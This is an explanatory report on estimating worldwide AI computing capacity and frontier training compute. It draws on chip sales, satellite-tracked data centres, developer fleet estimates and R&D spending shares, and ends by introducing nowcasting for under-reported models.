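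Nvidia publishes a figure close to R. Its accounts separate data-centre computing products from networking equipment, and revenue from the computing products was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, up from $38.9 billion the year before. Epoch assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of this is hardware and the rest is software and cloud services. The shares come mostly from executives' remarks on earnings calls, and the prices from press reports and analysts.

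In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation after the H100. If 97 per cent of that came from hardware and the average price was $37,000, Nvidia sold about 288,000 Blackwell chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100s, for a total of roughly 730,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's price range for these chips is $33,000 to $42,000, so uncertainty about price alone means the number sold could be anywhere from 254,000 to 323,000.

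Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI divides the sales between them by assuming a constant daily rate. Of the 91 days in this fiscal quarter, 65 fell in 2024, which puts about 206,000 of the chips in the fourth calendar quarter of 2024. The table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists 201,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 172,000 to 235,000.

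Prices are harder to estimate than revenue. Press reports put the price of an H100 between $20,000 and $40,000, partly because some reporters quote the price of the chip alone and others divide the price of a complete server by the number of chips in it. Nvidia sells both chips and servers, and Epoch doesn't know the proportions. An error in the estimated price is probably in the same direction for many quarters, so it won't average out when Epoch adds them up.

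Outsiders have had one good chance to check Epoch's model against Nvidia's own figures. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that outside China the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. In H100-equivalents, the model's total for the two generations is about 7 per cent below the total implied by Huang's figures.

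The Hopper half of that comparison is weaker evidence than the Blackwell half, because Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit Nvidia's Hopper disclosure. Epoch's *Changelog* describes how the group fixed a bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high. The corrected model then produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back close to the original estimate. The 15 per cent error on Blackwell is a fairer measure of how well the method works for Nvidia, the best-documented company in the industry.

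### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, another number format would usually give similar results, because using shorter numbers speeds up most chips by the same proportion. Peak speed doesn't reflect differences in memory and software, which can matter a lot when chips run models for customers. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck.

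The table combines Epoch's average prices with its speed conversions.

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Google TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
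| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |

Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay suppliers for them, so their spending figures don't include a profit margin like Nvidia's. Even within one company, computing power per dollar varies widely. Google's v6e provides three times as much as its v5e. An analyst who knows exactly how much Google spent can still be far off about its computing capacity if they get the date of the switch between the two chips wrong.

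### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google does not publish how many of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) it buys, but it buys them through Broadcom, which reported $20 billion in AI chip revenue for its fiscal year 2025. About 65 per cent of that came from custom processors rather than networking chips, and Epoch attributes roughly $12 billion to Google.

Epoch then has to work out the price from the production cost. A v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. If Broadcom keeps a margin m, Google pays $5,000 / (1 − m), which is $10,000 at a margin of 50 per cent and $14,300 at 65 per cent. Both margins are within Epoch's range, and the same spending buys 43 per cent more chips at the lower margin.

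Epoch bases its timing of the product switch largely on conversations with industry experts. In January 2026 it revised the timing and the margins after such conversations. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 per cent and their total cost by 3 per cent, but raised their estimated computing power by 36 per cent.

Broadcom's revenue has since become harder to divide among its customers. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, the company now also delivers TPUs for Anthropic and makes custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for one quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025, so a small error in Google's share now changes the estimated number of chips by much more.

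Amazon is the least well documented of the large suppliers. It doesn't report quarterly revenue from its Trainium chips, so Epoch first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from two large data centres and a guess at their share of the total. It arrived at about 2.5 million and noted in its database that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch adopted Amazon's number, which fixes the Trainium2 total to within perhaps 10 per cent. It had no comparable figure for the newer Trainium3 and left that chip out of its February model.

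For Huawei, Epoch mostly averages and weighs other analysts' counts. Its estimate for 2025 is 600,000 of the newer Ascend 910C and 200,000 of the older 910B, or 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because two other estimates fall below it. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each chip, or about 390,000 H100-equivalents. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Ascend chips in total, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China.

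Epoch also models AMD, whose AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, and the Chinese maker Cambricon, whose main product added fewer than 30,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. It leaves out Microsoft, Meta, Intel and some start-ups, which it thinks have together made less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power. For most chips it covers, the 90 per cent interval extends by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the estimate. For Nvidia's chips, the factor is about 1.2 in a typical quarter.

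### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

In its first estimate, published in January 2026, Epoch found that quarterly sales of computing power were growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The October 2026 estimate is 2.5. The two are compatible because they cover different periods. The first starts in 2022 and includes the 2023 rush for H100s, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold, while the second starts in 2024.

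Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between product generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next chips, called Rubin, but had booked no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

Both trend lines describe new capacity per quarter, although the title of the older one suggests total capacity, which can grow at a different rate. Epoch estimates that the total tripled in 2025, while installations that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the total tripled to 20 million, it was 6.7 million a year earlier, and buyers added 13.3 million in 2025. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, or 33 million, the total will reach about 53 million, 2.7 times its level at the start of the year. Another year of the same sales growth would lower the total's growth factor to 2.6. After a boom, the total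 keeps growing faster than sales for some time after sales growth slows, because the older stock is small compared with recent sales.

The latest measurement fits this pattern. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that total 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. Epoch's figures imply sales of about 12 million H100-equivalents up to mid-2025, so the total a year later was about 31 million.

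A single supplier's shipments can grow much faster for a quarter. Epoch's Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled because the average chip was also about a fifth faster. The increase of a million H100-equivalents equalled about 3 per cent of the world stock. Doubling every quarter would mean sixteenfold growth in a year, but large jumps followed by flatter periods are normal because Google's suppliers tend to switch production abruptly from one TPU to the next.

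These growth rates make it hard to extend the trend in frontier training compute very far. If the largest training runs keep growing by a factor of 4.6 a year and the stock of chips by 2.6, the largest run's share of the world's capacity must grow by a factor of 1.8 each year, or the runs must last longer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 per cent of working AI chips at the end of 2025, so there was still room for this. In an illustration from May 2026, Epoch supposed that the two companies have 20 per cent of the world's capacity and quadruple their own every year while the world's triples. They would then need about 80 per cent of the world's capacity within five years. If the world's capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 a year instead, they would need all of it in under four years.

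### From a sale to a working chip

A chip that a company has paid for may still be in a warehouse, or in a server waiting for electricity. Let S(t) be the stock sold by date t, and suppose every chip starts work L years after its sale. The working stock is then S(t − L). If the stock grows by a factor G each year, this equals

S(t) / G^L

Epoch's reference case assumes a lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its first use. On that assumption, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were working by then, because that many had been sold by the end of September. With a lag of two quarters, the number working would be 12 million.

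If an analyst assumes a lag that is too short by d years, the estimate is too high by a factor of G^d, and a lag too long by d years makes it too low by the same factor. Suppose the true lag at the end of 2025 was six months and the analyst assumed three. With G = 3, the estimate is too high by a factor of 3^0.25, or 1.32, close to the ratio of 16 million to 12 million in Epoch's data. Growth has slowed a little since. With G = 2.6, the same mistake makes the estimate too high by a factor of 1.27, and the 31 million chips sold by mid-2026 would correspond to about 24 million working chips with a lag of one quarter or 19 million with a lag of two.

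Chips don't all take equally long, but the spread matters much less than the average. Suppose half of them start work at once and the other half after six months. With G = 3, 79 per cent of the stock is working, compared with 76 per cent if every chip takes three months. (Working back from installed chips to past sales is far more sensitive, for reasons that belong to a later section.)

There is little direct evidence on how long the lag is. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The lag can begin before the chips reach a data centre, however, because Nvidia may book a sale when a server manufacturer takes them. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the company could ship "significantly more" chips but wondered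 whether customers would deploy them in time. One quarter is a reasonable central guess, but two quarters is also plausible, so the lag adds more uncertainty than the 7 per cent gap between Epoch's Nvidia model and Huang's figures.

### Missing quarters, old chips and revisions

The last quarter in a sales table is often incomplete. In Epoch's January 2026 table, the fourth quarter of 2025 includes less than four weeks of Nvidia's sales, because the company's latest accounts ended on 26 October. The table therefore lists 0.7 million H100-equivalents for that quarter, compared with 2.4 million for the third. Epoch marks such rows as incomplete, but a program that ignores this label would misread the difference as a collapse in sales.

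Epoch's method spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over the quarter, which causes a smaller error. When sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the last month of a quarter brings in about 36 per cent of the quarter's sales, but the method assigns it 33 per cent.

Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this has little effect on its estimate so far. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in its table, so the end-2025 stock would be only 8 per cent smaller even if owners had scrapped all of them. The correction could matter more if growth slows, since older chips would then make up more of the total.

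Inventory can make the total too low or too high. The total omits chips that Nvidia has made but not sold, and it includes chips still in a server manufacturer's warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its work on chip components adjusts for unsold stock on the balance sheets of Nvidia and AMD, because studying demand for memory or wafers requires knowing when a factory made a chip. That adjustment may be unusually large in 2026 because Rubin went into production before Nvidia booked any sales of it.

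Revisions to the database have changed the estimates for single suppliers substantially but have barely changed the world total. The January change to TPUs added about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, and the March correction to Trainium removed about 0.7 million, so the two nearly cancelled by chance. The original estimates were off by more than a quarter for Google and by a factor of 1.8 for Amazon.

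### Imports as a check

Customs records track the same chips independently of the makers' accounts. The Federal Reserve (2026) has published a monthly series of AI-related imports worldwide, starting in January 2022. If Epoch's sales estimates are roughly right, the value of imports should rise with them, and a monthly series can reveal a change of direction before the next quarterly accounts. The series is a poor check on the size of Epoch's estimates, because customs officials record values and broad product categories. To convert dollars to H100-equivalents, an analyst needs the same uncertain prices and product shares as before, and must also exclude ordinary computers and avoid double-counting chips that cross one border as components and another inside servers.

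Trade data are better at showing where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* introduces an explorer, released in October 2026, that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI computing power. Since 2022, an estimated 72 per cent has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Applying those shares to the mid-2026 total gives about 22 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 3 million for China.

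Smuggling makes the Chinese share less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, nearly as many as Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025 combined. At the upper end of Epoch's range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power. Smuggling doesn't affect the world total, because Nvidia booked the revenue wherever the chips went afterwards. The estimated 660,000 is only about 3 per cent of that total.

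Customs records sometimes reveal part of this trade. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* on trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 to 120,000 chips, or fewer if the value includes complete servers.

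## What do cluster records say about the largest training run a developer could make?

Chip sales show how much computing power the world has, but a training run uses one developer's chips, usually in one place. A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because the chips, with their servers and network equipment, draw about 145 megawatts (MW), so the site needs a substation, cooling equipment and local permits. Researchers use these traces to estimate how many chips a site holds, then try to find out who uses them. From a developer's total, they can calculate the largest training run it could make. Its actual run may be many times smaller because the developer also needs chips for experiments and customers.

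### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI maintains a public tracker of AI data centres. Its researchers start from news reports, permits and company announcements, then look for the site in satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

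The fans also help to show how much power the chips use. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so cooling capacity has to keep pace with the computing equipment. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its floor area, number of fans and fan diameter. The group then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

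IT power is the most electricity that the servers and network equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, a satellite image shows a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

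The model's results matched less closely when Epoch AI checked them against a different kind of reference figure, ranging from 77 to 118 per cent of it. That range may overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it on the reference data. A further analysis found that 80 per cent of IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

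Permits and company statements provide some of the missing information about a site's power capacity. Backup diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less, so an estimate from the permit alone can be too low. At Stargate Abilene, an OpenAI site in Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

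### Colossus 2, from megawatts to FLOP/s

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was still Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the site's IT power at 946 MW. The estimate relies heavily on the document SpaceX filed before listing its shares, which describes three groups of Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch AI used satellite images to help date them.

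| In operation by | Chips added | Server power added | Site total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | 1,112,000 |

Together that makes 440,000 chips and 830 MW of server power. Other computing equipment adds about 14 per cent, bringing the total to 946 MW.

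For most sites, analysts know the power but not the number of chips, so they have to calculate in the other direction. Each GB200 draws 1,833 watts, including its share of the server, and each GB300 draws 1,944 watts. The average for Colossus 2 is 1,916 watts, or about 2,185 watts after adding 14 per cent. This gives

946,000,000 W / 2,185 W per chip ≈ 433,000 chips

433,000 chips × 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

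The second line uses the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 reaches about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s in that format, so the site has the computing power of about 1.09 million H100s. The chip numbers in SpaceX's filing give 1.112 million, which is 2 per cent more.

Assuming the wrong chip causes a large error in the calculation. An H100 needs about 1,454 watts, so 946 MW would power 651,000 of them, which together would have 41 per cent less computing power than the site actually has. When nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring about a quarter before the site opened.

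Satellite images provide a partial check on the filing. In June 2026, the site's cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and its electricity supply about 900 MW. Both figures are slightly below 946 MW, but within the usual error of such estimates. They show that the site could run nearly all the chips in the filing, but not how many were running.

Colossus 2 quadrupled its computing power in eight months, so an estimate of a training run's compute there depends heavily on the run's date. A run that began in January 2026 would have started with a quarter as many chips as the site had in June. Multiplying the site's present capacity by the length of a past run will overestimate the compute that run used.

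### How much the datasets cover

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) published the most thorough public survey before the current tracker, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected data on just over 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and had at least 1 per cent of the computing power of the leading system at the time. They estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

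The dataset has better coverage of the clusters that matter most for frontier training. It includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's model database as of March 2025. That is enough to estimate a trend, but not to determine which cluster was the largest.

Pilz and colleagues estimated the trend from 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. Computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6. Power needs doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW of power.

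The current tracker covers more of the world's capacity and follows each site's construction over time. It started with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15 per cent of the chips delivered by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing power. For 3 December, Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model that also uses satellite images, but only paying customers can see it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

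The new data show that the largest sites are growing faster than before. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months (3.3x a year), according to Epoch AI. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months (2.3x a year). Computing power has grown faster because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

### Who uses the chips

The owner of a data centre is often not the developer that uses it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all 276,000 of its H100-equivalents, so Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists Anthropic as the user. Anthropic also uses part of Colossus 2. For many sites, the listed user is a guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user but marks this as speculative.

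Adding up data centres would therefore give poor totals for most developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) instead combines site data with power figures, financial accounts and estimates of chip ownership. Its totals include chips used for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | End of 2024, H100-equivalents | End of 2025, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval for 2025 |
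|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. The model uses a 10 per cent probability that the 1.9 GW includes cooling. A second method divides OpenAI's reported spending on rented computing by the market price of a chip-hour. For 2025 it gives 1.64 million chips, close to the power-based estimate, but for 2024 its estimate is about 30 per cent higher than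 the power-based one.

Anthropic's power figure comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI itself. Anthropic's reported spending on rented computing in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet than the memo implies, although cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. According to data centre records, the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held an estimated 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably used another 200,000 in Mississippi. It also rented Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, so a total above one million H100-equivalents is believable.

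For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is estimating how many of the company's chips its AI laboratory uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, that 69 per cent were running, and that DeepMind used 46 per cent of those. DeepMind's share could be from 32 to 67 per cent, and Epoch says in its documentation that the estimate involves "significant guesswork". Meta divides its chips between its laboratory and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were at the two Colossus sites.

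The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million working at the end of 2025. This fits Epoch AI's earlier judgement that the five together probably used less than half.

No comparable estimate exists yet for the end of 2026, but the fleets have grown. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects this to more than triple OpenAI's capacity, which would put it above 5 million H100-equivalents. According to You, Anthropic's spending is growing even faster, quadrupling each year. Some of Anthropic's new capacity comes from SpaceX, which also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October. SpaceXAI's own capacity may therefore shrink at times even as the Colossus sites grow.

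### From a fleet to a training run

A developer's fleet gives the compute of a training run through a slightly longer version of the hardware formula:

C = H × s × P × u × T

Here H is the fleet in H100-equivalents, s the share of it that works on the run, P the peak speed of an H100, u the utilisation and T the length of the run in seconds. Take a developer with 2 million H100-equivalents that puts 20 per cent of them on one run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 35 per cent utilisation. With a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the result is

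2,000,000 × 0.20 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP over the same 100 days needs about 33,000 H100-equivalents, under 2 per cent of the fleet. The table varies only the share of the fleet used.

| Share of the fleet on one run | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 5 per cent | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 20 per cent | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
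| 50 per cent | 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP |

The peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s is for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which would raise every total in the table, though probably by less than a factor of two.

The estimate also has to use the fleet that existed during the run. If a fleet quadruples every year and the run's midpoint is five months before the model's release, using the fleet at release makes the estimate 1.8 times too high.

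The tracker is most likely to miss small data centres, those under 100 MW. A 100 MW site full of Blackwell chips has about 116,000 H100-equivalents, which by the same formula could perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is about three times the Californian threshold, so a developer could train a model well above the threshold at a site that no public database lists.

### The share that goes to the final run

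The high estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is about 1.75 times the low one. For utilisation, the ratio is about 1.7. The share of the fleet used for one run is much less certain, because developers don't publish it. It could plausibly be 2 per cent or 40 per cent, a factor of 20.

Outsiders know more about how developers divide compute between research and customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development (R&D) and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI. R&D's share at Anthropic was therefore 60 per cent, and it has apparently risen since. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

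The division can also change from hour to hour. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules training around peak demand to save money. The share in the formula is therefore an average over the whole run.

Most R&D compute does not go into final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. About $500 million of this, or 9.6 per cent, paid for the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

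Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending in documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. They also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs. Denain and Wu divided each model's training compute by a chip's effective speed to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They compared the result with R&D spending over a period shifted one quarter earlier, because developers pay for a model before releasing it.

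| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, which is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video experiments.

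Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of spending, and that final runs keep chips busier than experiments do. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the FLOP. This matters less for the formula above, which uses a share of chip time and accounts for utilisation separately. A more serious limitation is that the numerators are themselves estimates of final runs, so using OpenAI's 9.6 per cent to estimate an OpenAI training run partly reuses an older estimate of the same kind.

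The ratios also cover all of a company's final runs over a whole year, so they can't replace s directly. Putting 20 per cent of a fleet on one run for 100 days uses 0.20 × 100/365, or 5.5 per cent, of a year's chip time if the fleet stays the same size. If R&D gets half of that chip time, the run uses 11 per cent of R&D chip time. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, that is slightly more than all final runs combined would use in a year. The 20 per cent in the example is therefore a fairly high share for one model, but still possible.

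A few known runs used only part of the developer's hardware. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but it trained Llama 4 Behemoth, an unreleased model and its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000. That was 13 per cent of the 248,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Meta's laboratory at the end of 2024. Anthropic says that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Over 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, a run below that limit would have needed less than 3 per cent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The largest models could have used far more, because the statement covers only most of them.

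Anthropic has started to publish some figures on how it uses its R&D compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. For the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the company's AI R&D compute, and R&D driven by AI systems took about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure shows how much compute went to a final training run. A one-week figure for final runs would also be hard to use, because the share might be close to zero between runs and very high during one.

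It is unclear whether the share of the fleet used for final training runs has risen or fallen since 2024. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so extra labour achieves less if compute stays the same. If developers respond by running more experiments, final runs could get a smaller share. In an earlier analysis of how long data centres take to build, Epoch AI expected that developers might instead give training a larger share, which could let them keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two. Anthropic's small models of 2026 fit Tadepalli's argument better, but they come from only one company.

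### How long a run lasts

Developers have also made their largest runs bigger by running them for longer. Epoch AI found that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 leading language models released since 2020. Leading clusters have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the two together give a factor of 3.5. The largest runs have grown by a factor of 4.6 a year, so other changes must have contributed, such as the move to 8-bit arithmetic.

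Longer training eventually stops paying off, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and better methods. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date and keeps the hardware and methods it started with. If their combined efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts T years before the deadline achieves a useful total proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

Starting earlier makes the first factor larger, but it makes the second smaller because the run uses older technology. The product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35. The combined factor is 4.05, so g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. With uncertainty about the inputs, the interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

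The trend in training time would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and reaches the limit in May 2027, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would last about seven and a half months. A run of that length would use more than twice the 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in the example above. But developers of the newest closed models rarely disclose training times, so it is hard to check whether the trend has continued.

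The limit depends on how fast methods improve. If algorithms now improve by a factor of 10 a year instead of 3, the same formula gives a limit of 4.6 months. The model also makes the overly strict assumption that a run can't be upgraded partway through. Epoch AI thinks engineers can add new chips during a run, and a developer can change its training data at any time. Such changes weaken the case for a short run. If training time stops growing while the other trends continue, growth in the largest runs will slow from a factor of 4.6 a year to about 3.3.

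### Runs across several sites

Satellite records set a weaker limit on the size of a training run if developers can spread it over several data centres, which Pilz and colleagues expect them to do as single sites run into limits on power. Colossus 2 alone could perform about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at the 16-bit speed and 35 per cent utilisation, if SpaceXAI took back the chips it shares.

Communication is the main obstacle. During pretraining, groups of chips work on different text and must regularly combine the resulting changes to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of changes in 16-bit numbers takes up two terabytes. A 10-terabit-per-second link between two sites would take 1.6 seconds to send it. That delay is tolerable if the chips exchange changes once a minute, but not if they do so every second.

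Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites, because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks. A distant site can do that with its own copy of the model, as long as it receives updated parameters from time to time.

Many runs fit on one site. Amazon's Indiana campus held about 39 per cent of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, more than enough for a run using 20 per cent of the fleet. But a single entry in the tracker may cover more than one cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, usually when they are less than 10 kilometres apart, even if no network connects them.

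A single-site limit is probably least useful for Google. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in operation in September 2025, but made an exception for Google, which they described as the master of training across data centres. If they are right, the limit on a Google run is DeepMind's whole fleet, and Epoch AI's interval for that fleet is the widest of the five.

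## How can models whose compute is not yet reported be allowed for?

Cluster records show how large a training run could have been. A database of released models comes closer to showing how much compute was actually used, but it is least complete for the most recent months because many new models don't have a compute figure yet. Statisticians in other fields have worked with similarly delayed records for decades. They use past reporting delays to estimate how many recent events are still unreported, and call the result a nowcast.

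The method began in insurance. Insurers must set money aside for accidents that have happened but have not yet been reported to them, which *Predicting IBNYR Events and Delays* calls "incurred but not yet reported" claims. Epidemiologists later used the same idea for AIDS and then for faster outbreaks. In *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, Höhle and an der Heiden studied a wave of severe E. coli infections. Case reports went from hospitals to local health departments, then to state authorities, and then to the national institute, so the counts for the latest days were too low when officials needed to know whether the outbreak was still going on.

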